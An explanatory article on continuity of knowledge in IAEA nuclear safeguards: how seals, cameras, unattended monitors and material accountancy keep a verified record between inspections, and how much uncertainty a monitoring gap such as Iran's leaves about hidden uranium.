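# Continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards and what is lost when monitoring lapses

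## What is continuity of knowledge, and why do inspectors need it?

Continuity of knowledge is an uninterrupted and authentic record showing that nuclear material, equipment or data has not changed unnoticed since inspectors verified it. The term comes from nuclear safeguards, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors are absent from most sites most of the time, so what they can conclude about the time between visits depends on what seals, cameras and other instruments recorded. If that record breaks, there is a gap, meaning a period in which inspectors received no usable record from a place or activity they had been monitoring. The leading case is Iran, where inspectors have faced such gaps since 2021.

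### What the IAEA verifies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every party outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. A state normally does so through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. The state declares what it has and reports changes, and inspectors check the declaration independently. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists what inspectors try to detect under such an agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. Diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can find diversion without proving that a bomb project exists.

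Continuity of knowledge helps mainly at declared sites, because a camera in a declared storage hall cannot show what happens in an undeclared one. For undeclared sites, the IAEA relies on other information and, in states that have accepted it, on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

The central method is nuclear material accountancy, which is bookkeeping based on measured quantities. The plant operator divides the site into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes inventory. The state passes the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare them with their own measurements, mainly during a physical inventory verification, when they count and measure the declared stock on site. Any difference between the books and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for.

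Some of these measurements take much more work than others. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes three levels of checks. Inspectors first count items, which shows whether a whole container is missing. To detect whether someone has removed part of a container's contents, they weigh the container and measure the radiation it emits, with an uncertainty of roughly 1 to 10 percent. To detect small shortfalls spread over many containers, they take samples for laboratory analysis, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent.

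Containment and surveillance complement the accounts by bridging the time between inspections with physical barriers, seals, and cameras or other recording devices. *Increasing Importance of Containment and Surveillance* (1979) quotes the model agreement for treaty safeguards, which made accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance" and gave containment and surveillance a complementary role. The IAEA still ranks them this way. Accountancy comes first because only a measurement can establish how much material is in a container. A camera cannot weigh anything, and an intact seal is evidence only that nobody opened the container.

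### The definition

The IAEA's glossary often uses the term "continuity of knowledge" but has no separate entry for it, so its meaning has to be inferred from related entries. The glossary describes containment as the structural features of a facility, container or piece of equipment that maintain continuity of knowledge by preventing undetected access to items or undetected movement of them. For example, someone with cutters can get through a wire seal, but the broken seal will be evidence of access. Surveillance is the collection of information for the same purpose, by inspectors' direct observation or by recording devices. It covers nuclear material, the containment itself, the IAEA's own equipment and activities on the site.

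Laboratory researchers define continuity of knowledge more directly. *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018), following a 2014 conference paper by Dianna Blair and N. C. Rowe, defines it as uninterrupted and authentic information about nuclear material, sufficient for the IAEA to draw definitive conclusions that nobody is diverting it. A recording with two blank weeks is not uninterrupted, and even a complete recording fails the test of authenticity if somebody could have fed the camera false images. "Definitive" is stronger than the IAEA's own wording. In its glossary, the agency disclaims absolute assurance and refers to credible assurance instead. The weaker standard is probably more realistic, because any device can fail or be defeated by a clever enough opponent.

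Finch and colleagues treat continuity of knowledge as an outcome that inspectors must first attain and then maintain, rather than as a process. Installing cameras is therefore not enough to establish it. Inspectors must first measure the material to establish a baseline, a verified starting inventory from which they can track later changes. If nobody measured a container's contents before sealing it, inspectors can tell from an intact seal only that the contents have not changed, not what they are.

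Inspectors can sometimes reverse the order. Under the IAEA's glossary, they may "freeze" unverified material by sealing it until they can measure it. A measurement in June then also establishes what was in the container in January, but only if the seal has stayed intact since January.

*The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes what happens when that link is missing. An instrument inside an enrichment plant might flag material as abnormal while no inspector is there. If nothing contains or watches that material until inspectors arrive, and they then find nothing odd in the storage cylinders, it is unclear how they can follow up on the alarm with no object to examine. The available remedies were mostly arrays of cameras or seals applied by the plant's own staff, and the paper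 warns that these might need their own backup system.

### Why not simply measure again?

Inspectors need continuity of knowledge mostly to keep costs down. According to the IAEA, containment and surveillance cover the periods when the inspector is absent and confirm that a previously verified inventory has not changed, which reduces the need to remeasure it. This also helps the operator, because every remeasurement interrupts work at the plant. There are also few inspectors. *Containment and surveillance* (1997), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that the IAEA's Safeguards Department had just over 200 designated inspectors at the end of 1990.

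Blair, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), in *A New Look at Continuity of Knowledge*, expected the pressure to grow as nuclear industry spread to more countries, and saw continuity of knowledge as one place to save money without losing effectiveness. *The Importance of Establishing and Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge*, which has contributors from the IAEA and the American laboratories, attributes the growing pressure to supply chains. Uranium mined in one country will go through conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication in several others, and inspectors have to follow each transfer. Blair and colleagues also call continuity of knowledge one of the IAEA's "fundamental measures". The formal ranking gives that title to accountancy, but the two descriptions are compatible because continuity of knowledge justifies inspectors in relying on the accountancy figures after they have left.

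If a seal fails after an inspector has relied on it for five years instead of measuring the material again, the only measurement available is five years old. Inspectors can reweigh a container in a storage hall, though this is tedious. Finch and colleagues discuss spent reactor fuel in underground repositories, which nobody can feasibly re-verify once the fuel is in place and the repository is closed. For such fuel, they describe two independent measures working side by side. The second is a cross-check rather than a backup, so they count continuity of knowledge as lost if either measure fails its check.

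### How much material matters, and how quickly

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 4 percent for power reactor fuel. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low enriched uranium. At 20 percent or more, it is called highly enriched uranium (HEU) and can be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas, so a conversion plant first turns it into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which operators often store in steel cylinders.

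The IAEA judges how serious a loss of uranium would be by the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses in conversion and manufacture, and it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. For HEU, the significant quantity is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, which at 60 percent enrichment is about 42 kg of uranium, or about 62 kg of UF6. For low enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, which at 4 percent enrichment is almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium. A significant quantity at 60 percent enrichment is therefore far easier to hide or carry off than one at 4 percent.

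How quickly a state could misuse nuclear material matters as much as the amount. Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into the finished metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the necessary plants already exist, the state has tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the conversion plant and to assemble the device.

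| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| HEU as UF6, oxide or another pure compound | 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

The timeliness goal in the last column is the period within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should "correspond approximately" to conversion time. If a state would need most of a year to make weapon components from its low enriched uranium, a yearly check can still give warning. HEU needs to be checked about once a month. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear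 material or activity.

The monthly goal matches the conversion time for HEU only loosely. A state that removed a cylinder of highly enriched UF6 the day after a check could, by the IAEA's estimate, have metal components one to three weeks later, before the next monthly check. The goal therefore limits a state's head start but doesn't guarantee detection before the components are ready. Instruments that transmit their readings can allow earlier detection without another visit.

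These figures lead to two kinds of inspection. For each accounting period, usually a year according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017), inspectors try to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing, including through many small removals. During the year, they also make shorter checks to catch a single large removal in time. Intact seals make these shorter checks practical because inspectors do not have to weigh every cylinder of HEU twelve times a year.

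### Stock, flow and identity

A safeguards record can describe a stock (how much material exists at a given time), a flow (how much a plant made or moved over a period), or the identity of an item (whether a cylinder, for example, is the same one, with the same contents, that the inspector saw before). Inspectors normally receive all three kinds of information together and have little reason to separate them. After a gap in monitoring they have to, because a method that restores one kind may not help restore the others.

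Inspectors can in principle measure a stock whenever they have access to all of it. They can't measure a past flow this way, because stock figures from the beginning and end of a period give only the net change. A plant that took in 20 kg and sent out 20 kg would have the same figures as one that did nothing. Only separate items, such as cylinders, drums and fuel assemblies, have an identity. Once an operator feeds the gas from a cylinder into the centrifuges, it mixes with other gas, and nobody can follow that particular uranium.

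Labels are weak evidence of an item's identity. The IAEA's accounting rules forbid two batches in the same area from carrying the same identifier at the same time, but a different batch may have carried that identifier last year. Concealment methods can exploit this weakness. Those listed in the IAEA's glossary include replacing diverted items with dummies and borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection. When material is borrowed, the stock is real and correct on the day of the inspection, but its origin is misrepresented.

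Suppose that in January an inspector weighs a cylinder of UF6, measures its enrichment, and finds 30 kg of uranium at 60 percent, which is 18 kg of uranium-235. The inspector seals the cylinder and records the seal's number and markings. Because the contents are highly enriched uranium, someone checks the seal every month. In June the seal is intact, its number and markings match the January record, and the cylinder wall shows no cut or weld. The inspector can conclude, without measuring the uranium again, that this is the same cylinder and that nothing was added or removed, so it still holds 18 kg of uranium-235.

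Suppose the monthly checks stop in February and the seal is missing in June. The missing seal does not prove that anyone took uranium, since seals also break by accident. The inspector weighs the cylinder and measures the enrichment again, and the result is still 30 kg at 60 percent. The stock is as well established as it was in January, but it may not be the same uranium. Somebody could have emptied the cylinder in March and refilled it from another source in May, leaving the original 18 kg out of sight for longer than the one to three weeks that conversion takes. Whether another source existed depends on how much 60 percent uranium the country's enrichment plants made between February and June. The inspector cannot determine that flow by measuring this cylinder.

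## How do seals, cameras and monitors keep the record between inspections?

An inspector who finds a seal intact can rely on a measurement made months earlier. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, cameras show what moved around it, and unattended monitors measure radiation or other properties of the material. Inspectors combine these devices because each records something the others miss.

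### Seals

A seal is useful evidence only if it is properly attached to a sound container. The IAEA treats the seal as one part of a sealing system, along with the container and the means of attachment, usually a loop of metal wire or optical fibre. Inspectors have to examine all three. On a steel cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, for example, an intact seal is weak evidence if the wire no longer runs through the fitting that holds the valve cover shut, or if the cylinder wall shows signs of repair.

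Examining the container can be the hardest part. A storage container for spent fuel may weigh many tonnes, and checking its underside would mean lifting it. Inspectors can avoid this by sealing the container to something immovable. If that seal is intact, the container has not moved and nobody has had access to its underside.

Passive seals have no electronics to monitor them, and inspectors use each one only once. Each seal has a unique number, but numbers are easy to reproduce, so inspectors also compare unique patterns or markings on the seal's body with the record from when they attached it. Until recently, this often meant removing the seal and sending it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes the gradual replacement of these seals with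 a passive seal that inspectors can verify on the spot. This saves work and avoids a wait for results from Vienna, which for highly enriched uranium would use up part of the one month allowed by the timeliness goal.

An active seal logs the time of each opening and closing. Its battery-powered circuit continuously monitors the seal's loop, for instance by sending light through an optical fibre. Suppose an operator opens a container for a declared withdrawal on 4 May at 10:00 and closes it at 10:40. An inspector who arrives in June can read those times from the log and go straight to the camera images for those forty minutes. With a passive seal, the inspector would know only that someone had opened the container since the last check.

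A log like this is useful only if nobody can edit it afterwards. Active seals therefore protect their identity and data cryptographically, an approach also found in proposals for tamper-evident logs of AI computing. The newest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, is named for asymmetric cryptography, in which a device signs data with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. By mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed it in eight facilities in four states and had finished designing a wireless version. Active seals are reusable, and inspectors can read them in the field or, where the state agrees, remotely. Their main disadvantage is that they need batteries, unlike passive seals.

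Sealing every container separately is slow in a large store. A newer device, the laser curtain, monitors a whole area instead and registers anything that enters it. The IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024. One curtain can replace many seals, but if it stops working, the record is interrupted for every container behind it.

### Cameras

A seal does not record what happens around a container. If a crane carries a sealed cylinder from one end of a hall to the other, the seal stays intact. Cameras record such movements. They also monitor material that cannot be kept under seal because the operator needs to use it.

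Safeguards cameras mostly take still images at set intervals rather than filming continuously. The interval depends on how long the relevant operation takes. If moving a heavy container out of a hall takes at least half an hour, a camera taking a picture every five minutes will record it at least six times. A camera can also take extra pictures when the scene changes or another sensor detects something, which adds detail when it matters without filling the storage with pictures of an empty hall.

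The camera stores its images inside a housing that reveals tampering, and a battery keeps it running for a limited time if the mains supply fails. Authentication assures inspectors that an image is genuine and came from that camera. The camera usually signs each image as it records it, so any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. The images are also encrypted so that only authorised IAEA staff can view them. Inspectors don't need encryption to confirm that an image is genuine, but operators have good reason to want it because the images show the inside of their plants.

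Authentication depends on the device that signs the data. Under a strict IAEA rule, if someone compromises a component that holds secrets critical to the device's security, such as a signing key, the agency can no longer authenticate the data or use them for independent observations, even if the pictures are accurate. Before approving equipment, the agency reviews it for weaknesses, sometimes with outside experts. It also sets special procedures for equipment that it shares with a state or an operator, so that its conclusions do not depend on the party it is inspecting.

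Someone has to review the pictures before they count as evidence, comparing any activity they show with what the operator declared. If a container leaves the hall at the time of a declared shipment, the pictures match the declaration. If a container leaves with no shipment declared, or a declared shipment doesn't appear in the pictures, the reviewer asks the operator to explain. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces 288 a day, or nearly 9,000 a month, and most of them show nothing of interest.

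Software now does part of this work. By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorised image analysis based on deep learning, a form of AI, at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reported a substantial reduction in the time inspectors spend on review, but did not give error rates. Missed movements matter more for safeguards than false alarms, because an inspector can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while nobody may ever look at an image of a real movement that the software missed.

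### Monitors that measure

A camera image of a cylinder does not show the enrichment of the uranium inside. Unattended monitoring systems provide some of the information that cameras miss. They run continuously without an inspector, and combine radiation detectors or other sensors with a cabinet of electronics for data collection, power and communication.

The simplest of these systems count or detect movements. At reactors that refuel while running, a detector can count the bundles of used fuel as they pass into the storage pool. A radiation passage monitor detects nuclear material going through a gateway. Other systems track the operation of a plant. One type used at research reactors measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate how much heat the reactor produced. Inspectors can use the result to determine whether the operator used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear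 material, and whether the quantity could have been substantial.

The online enrichment monitor does a similar job in a centrifuge plant, on a pipe that carries uranium hexafluoride gas. A detector measures the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at a characteristic energy, which indicates how much uranium-235 is in that stretch of pipe. Sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which indicate the total amount of uranium there. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the enrichment. If a plant declares that it is producing uranium enriched to 4 percent and the enrichment of the gas in the pipe rises to 20 percent, the change appears in the data without anyone taking a sample.

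The monitor does not show how much uranium the plant produced. Gas at 4 percent gives the same enrichment reading whether it flows quickly or slowly. To establish the quantity, inspectors need other data, such as the weights of the cylinders that the plant filled. The United States has handed over to the IAEA an unattended system that determines both the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in the cylinders that hold an enrichment plant's feed, product and depleted uranium.

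Together these instruments can record a flow of material, which inspectors cannot recover by measuring the stock later. A gap in their data is therefore more serious than a gap at a store where nothing moves. If a camera in a quiet storage hall fails for a week, inspectors can recount and remeasure the contents, but if the monitors at an operating enrichment plant fail for a week, there is no independent real-time measurement of that week's production.

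### Remote transmission and early warning

Originally, inspectors had to visit a site to collect the data from its devices, so a camera that failed the day after a visit could go unnoticed until the next one. Devices with remote data transmission send their data securely to Vienna or a regional office and keep a recording as a backup. If the connection fails for a day, the images should still be in the camera.

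Much of the data the devices send describes their own condition, including signs of malfunction, reduced capacity or tampering. The IAEA calls this state-of-health data. If technicians see a camera's battery voltage falling, for example, they can replace the battery before the camera stops. For highly enriched uranium, technicians who learn of a dead camera the same day have most of the month left to repair it and check the material, but if they discover the failure only at the next monthly visit, the deadline has already arrived.

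The IAEA says its investment in remote data collection, unattended monitoring and surveillance has played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities in Ukraine, where the war prevents inspectors from travelling freely. Transfers of spent fuel from three Ukrainian power plants to a central store at Chornobyl were suspended in 2022. Even after they resumed, the agency still relied on unattended monitoring with remote transmission at the store. Such monitoring works only while the devices have power and the state allows the data to leave the country.

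The latest overall figures are for 2025, when the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. They come from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The most recent available count of remotely monitored sites is from 2023, when the IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities. It carried out verification at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, so remote transmission covered roughly one in eight. Many of the others hold very little nuclear material, so the share of important sites with remote transmission is probably higher.

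The number of seals that inspectors verify each year fell from about 27,900 in 2021 to 26,000 in 2023, according to the IAEA. Coverage may not have weakened, since area monitoring can replace individual seals and inspectors may be checking some seals less often. The totals alone do not show why the number fell.

The devices rarely fail. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reported availability above 99.9 percent for its digital cameras, electronic seals and measuring systems in the field. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, so the reported level means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. The calculation does not account for what the device was monitoring or how long a failure lasted, so a one-hour camera outage counts the same as a two-month one. The figure also gives little information about the risk that a state will disconnect working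 equipment, which is a different kind of event from a system failure.

### Why use two independent measures?

Inspectors try not to rely on a single device for material that is very difficult to remeasure. Spent fuel in a welded storage container is a typical case, because the fuel is intensely radioactive and opening the container would be a major operation. The IAEA normally applies two separate measures to the same material in such cases, an approach called dual containment and surveillance. In the year to June 2025, it approved such an arrangement for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

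The benefit of using two measures depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. If each fails once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million uses. Two cameras in the same hall will fail together far more often, because they depend on the same lights and often on the same power supply. A camera and a passive seal are a better pair. The seal works in the dark and without electricity, while the camera can record someone approaching the container even if the seal later breaks by accident.

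When one of the two measures fails, the other can usually support the inspectors' conclusion until they restore both, but only if it covers the same ways of removing the material. A seal on a container's lid cannot replace a camera that was used to show whether the whole container left the building, unless the inspector can also confirm that the container is still there. Underground repositories are an exception, because under Finch and colleagues' rule for them, one measure cannot replace the other.

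In such cases it makes sense to look for problems before the material becomes inaccessible. The IAEA describes a Near Real Time System that automatically compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards equipment. Before an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut, the system can notify the operator that the necessary data have arrived and that the declarations are consistent with both the data and earlier declarations. The operator may then go ahead. The IAEA has built a first prototype for the plant in Finland that will pack spent fuel for underground disposal. If a camera has failed, inspectors can find out while they can still measure the fuel.

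### What happens when the lights fail?

Suppose a camera covers a hall that holds twenty cylinders of highly enriched uranium hexafluoride. Seventeen cylinders have seals, and the other three do not because the operator is drawing material from them. The lights fail at 2 a.m. on 3 March, and every image is black until 9 a.m. Safeguards staff call an irregularity like this an anomaly.

The reviewer first establishes whether the camera or the lighting was at fault. The state-of-health data show that the camera had power and that its housing stayed closed. The images arrived on schedule, each with a valid signature. The camera therefore worked but the hall was dark, so the record for those seven hours is authentic but can't show what happened there.

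Next, the reviewer compares the last clear image before the failure with the first one after it. Both show twenty cylinders in the same positions. The operator's maintenance log records a failed circuit, and the active seals, if the hall has any, show no openings during the night. If the door has a radiation monitor, its data show whether anything radioactive went through. This evidence makes an innocent explanation more likely, but it does not establish what is in the cylinders, because an object that looks like a cylinder in a photograph may have different contents.

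Under the IAEA's general rule, an anomaly in containment or surveillance does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material, and inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the material itself. This protects the operator, since a failed lamp is not evidence of diversion. But a good explanation from the operator is not enough to resolve the anomaly, because proof that a circuit failed does not show how much uranium is in the hall.

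An inspector therefore visits the site, counts the cylinders and examines the seals. The seventeen sealed cylinders don't need remeasuring if each seal, its attachment and its cylinder pass the examination, because the earlier measurement of their contents, from January for example, still holds. The three unsealed cylinders had only the camera, so the inspector weighs them, measures their enrichment and compares the results with the operator's books, allowing for any declared withdrawals. If one of the seventeen seals is broken, the inspector must measure that cylinder too.

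Most anomalies of this kind will probably end here, with three or four measurements that match the accounts within their uncertainty. If a cylinder is missing or contains much less uranium than it should, the discrepancy is in the material itself, and inspectors must explain it through the accounts. Because the uranium is highly enriched, they should know which case they have within about a month of their last satisfactory check. Remote transmission helps a great deal because the reviewer can notice the black images on the morning of 3 March instead of at the end of the month.

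### Ordinary causes of gaps

Gaps have many causes besides deliberate concealment. Their effect on the record depends on which devices are involved and whether those devices were still recording.

| Cause | Effect on the record | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Cameras and monitors stop when their batteries run down; passive seals keep working | Backup batteries and early warning |
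| Full storage | A device stops recording or overwrites its oldest data | Spare capacity and remote copies |
| Missed servicing | Batteries run down, parts wear out and full storage stays full | Preventive maintenance and duplicate equipment |
| Accidental seal breakage | The container loses its protection, at an unknown time if the seal was passive | Prompt notification, a second measure or remeasurement |
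| Withheld data | Devices may have recorded everything, but inspectors cannot read it | Later release of complete, authentic data |
| Withdrawn inspectors | Nobody on site checks passive seals, collects local recordings or repairs equipment | Remote transmission, where it continues |

Seals are broken by accident often enough that the IAEA has a procedure for it. If someone breaks a seal by mistake or in an emergency, or may have to break one, the agency expects to be told by the fastest means available unless it has agreed otherwise. Some agreements allow the operator to remove particular seals after giving advance notice. Prompt notice shortens the period inspectors are unsure about and lets them check the material before the operator moves it or mixes it with other material.

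Withheld data differ from the technical failures in the table because the record may still exist. When Iran kept IAEA camera recordings in its own custody from 2021, inspectors could not use them at the time but might have been able to later. A camera without power would have recorded nothing. Late recordings can close a gap only if they are complete and inspectors can still authenticate them.

Inspectors may also have to leave for reasons unrelated to their equipment, as when the IAEA decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons after the military attacks of June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Passive seals keep working with nobody present, so a seal that survives such an absence can still provide evidence about the whole period once an inspector examines it. A year later, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the agency's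 first goal on returning would be to check the seals on previously inspected material and whether any of that material was missing. Even if the seals are intact, inspectors would confirm this far too late to meet a timeliness goal of one month.

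## After a gap, what can be measured again and what cannot?

A measurement made after a gap can establish what material is present that day but not how it came to be there, because many different histories can end in the same stock. Suppose a store held 500 kg of uranium when monitoring stopped and holds 480 kg when it resumes. The operator could have only shipped out 20 kg. It could instead have shipped out 100 kg and brought in 80 kg of new production, or moved all 500 kg to another building for six months and returned 480 kg.

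These histories all lead to the same weight, so weighing the material more carefully cannot tell them apart. To do that, an inspector needs evidence that differs between them, such as a log of door openings or a stock of feed material that is smaller than it should be. Seals, cameras and monitors produce such evidence as events happen. After a gap, inspectors have to look for it elsewhere, and they will not always find it because some events leave no other evidence.

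Measuring more properties of the material helps only if those properties would differ between the possible histories. Finch and colleagues considered whether weight, radiation or temperature could identify a particular disposal canister of spent fuel. They noted that operators will probably load most canisters to reach similar values, so one canister could easily pass for another.

### What inspectors can recover

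Declared material is easy to verify again after a gap if inspectors can reach it, because they can count, weigh and sample it. The IAEA calls an inspection of this kind between two annual inventories an interim inventory verification, and lists re-establishing the inventory as one of its purposes.

Inspectors cannot measure what was produced or moved during the gap. The operator may have made more material than it presents, and weighing a cylinder cannot establish whether it left the site and came back.

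The absence of undeclared activity is harder still to verify, because there is no object to measure. An inspector who finds a workshop empty in June cannot conclude from that alone that it was empty in earlier months. *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2013) distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration, meaning that all the declared material is still in peaceful use, from its completeness, meaning that there is nothing else to declare. Remeasuring a declared stock tests correctness but does little to establish completeness, which depends on evidence about everywhere else.

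### The accountancy equation and its uncertainty

Inspectors normally test an operator's accounts by calculating the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a period between two inventories:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Positive material unaccounted for (MUF) means that less material is present than the books show, and negative MUF means that more appears to be present. In a store of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and a nonzero figure indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. In a plant that processes powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects a nonzero figure because every measurement has some error and some material stays behind in pipes and vessels.

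Measurement uncertainty is usually given as a standard deviation. About two thirds of measurements usually fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and about 95 percent within two. When the errors in the four terms of MUF are independent, the uncertainty of MUF is the square root of the sum of the terms' squared uncertainties.

The store opens with 500 kg and later holds 480 kg. If inspectors measure each stock to 0.5 percent, the uncertainties are 2.5 kg and 2.4 kg. According to complete records, the operator removed 20 kg and added nothing, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 0 − 20 − 480, or zero. Its uncertainty is the square root of 2.5² + 2.4², or about 3.5 kg. If the removal was also measured to 0.5 percent, its error is only 0.1 kg, which makes no practical difference. An inspector can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 7 kg is missing. If the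 uranium is enriched to 60 percent, that is one sixth of a significant quantity.

The calculation assumes independent errors. If the same scale reads 0.5 percent too high on both occasions, the stocks come out as 502.5 kg and 482.4 kg, and most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The uncertainty is larger at large plants. In the 1970s, the IAEA used operating experience to set the uncertainties it expects when a plant closes its balance. They range from 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment to 25 percent for waste storage, with plutonium reprocessing at 1 percent. If a reprocessing plant handled 5,000 kg of plutonium between inventories and the 1 percent applied to all of it, the uncertainty would be 50 kg, compared with a significant quantity of 8 kg. Even an unbroken record therefore leaves some doubt about the amount. But the size of that doubt is known, so measurement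 error is a poor explanation for a MUF several times its uncertainty.

That test works only when the additions and removals are complete. The uncertainty of MUF covers errors in measured quantities, not material that nobody recorded. Suppose the operator makes 30 kg of uranium during the year, leaves it out of the books and keeps it in another building. It is missing from both the additions and the closing stock, so MUF is still zero.

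### What a twelve-month gap does to the sum

Now suppose the store holds a verified 500 kg when monitoring lapses for 12 months. A plant elsewhere in the country could have produced up to 10 kg a month of the same material, and no trustworthy record shows whether it did. When inspectors return, the store holds 480 kg. The operator declares that it lost 20 kg in an accident, and nobody can check this.

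If no uranium entered or left the country, the amount held somewhere else is:

held elsewhere = 500 kg + production − genuine loss − 480 kg

Production lies between 0 and 120 kg, and the genuine loss between 0 and 20 kg. The amount held elsewhere could therefore be anything from zero, if the plant stood idle and the accident happened as declared, to 140 kg, if the plant ran at full capacity and there was no accident. MUF on the operator's books is zero in every case. At 60 percent enrichment, 140 kg of uranium would be more than three significant quantities.

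A scale ten times as accurate would hardly help inspectors. It would cut the uncertainty of the 480 kg from 2.4 kg to 0.24 kg, but the amount held elsewhere could still be anything from 0 to 140 kg. The uncertainty of MUF would fall only from 3.5 kg to 2.5 kg, because the opening measurement was made before the gap and nobody can repeat it. A monitor that had recorded the plant's output to within 0.5 percent would have left an uncertainty of at most 0.6 kg in 120 kg of production.

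A range of 0 to 140 kg also differs from a margin of error. When a scale reads 480 kg give or take 2.4 kg, values close to 480 are the most likely, and weighing again can narrow the spread. The range for the hidden amount comes from what was possible during the gap, and the calculation doesn't make its midpoint, 70 kg, more likely than 0 or 140 kg.

### How the range grows

The largest amount that could be held elsewhere is the disputed loss plus the plant's monthly capacity for each month of the gap. The table gives this maximum in kilograms for different gap lengths and plant sizes, with the disputed loss fixed at 20 kg.

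| Length of gap | No production possible | 2 kg a month | 5 kg a month | 10 kg a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 months | 20 | 26 | 35 | 50 |
| 6 months | 20 | 32 | 50 | 80 |
| 12 months | 20 | 44 | 80 | 140 |
| 24 months | 20 | 68 | 140 | 260 |

The length of a gap is a poor guide to its seriousness. Two years without monitoring in a country that cannot enrich uranium leaves 20 kg in doubt, while three months in a country that can make 10 kg a month leaves 50 kg. At 60 percent enrichment, the amount that could be hidden reaches one significant quantity, about 42 kg, after a little over two months with the largest plant in the table and after 11 months with the smallest.

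These figures are valid only if inspectors know the plant's capacity. If the state can build and install new equipment during the gap, the capacity is uncertain too. For example, if output starts at 10 kg a month and rises by 1 kg every month, twelve months' production is 186 kg instead of 120 kg, and the top of the range is 206 kg. Losing monitoring of centrifuge production, as happened in Iran, therefore matters even though centrifuges contain no uranium when they leave the workshop.

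Once monitoring resumes, inspectors can record everything the plant makes, so the range of 0 to 140 kg stops growing. They still carry the full range forward each year until they find evidence about the gap itself.

### Evidence that can narrow the range

Inspectors would naturally begin with the operator's own records. Safeguards agreements require operating records as well as accounts, including the data behind each change in quantity, the calibration of tanks and instruments, and a description of what the operator did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. In the example, records of the last kind are relevant to the disputed 20 kg. If inspectors use them to find contaminated equipment and waste drums that account for at least 15 kg, the top of the range falls from 140 kg to 125 kg. The result will be rough, because at the 25 percent uncertainty that the IAEA expects for waste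 storage, 20 kg of uranium in drums could be measured only to within about 5 kg.

An operator with something to hide can also falsify records. The risk is smaller when several sets of documents have to agree, such as laboratory results, shipping papers and weighing records, particularly if some come from another company or country.

Input materials can set a firmer limit on how much an enrichment plant could have made. To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a plant needs roughly 150 kg of natural uranium if the uranium it discards contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Producing 120 kg would take about 18 tonnes. If inspectors establish that no more than 6 tonnes of natural uranium has left the country's verified stocks, the plant made at most 40 kg. With the whole loss still in dispute, the range narrows to between 0 and 60 kg.

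This limit holds only if inspectors know all the feed. Secret imports or an undeclared mine would invalidate it. A plant that starts with uranium enriched to 20 percent needs only three or four kilograms of it for each kilogram at 60 percent, so inspectors must account for that stock much more closely.

Isotopic traces and imagery usually provide narrower information. Dust particles from a plant can show that somebody handled uranium enriched to 60 percent there, but a few particles don't reveal whether the plant made 1 kg or 100 kg. Satellite pictures can show that a building had no roof or no power supply for four months, which limits its possible output to eight months of production, or 80 kg. They don't show what the machines were doing while the building was intact.

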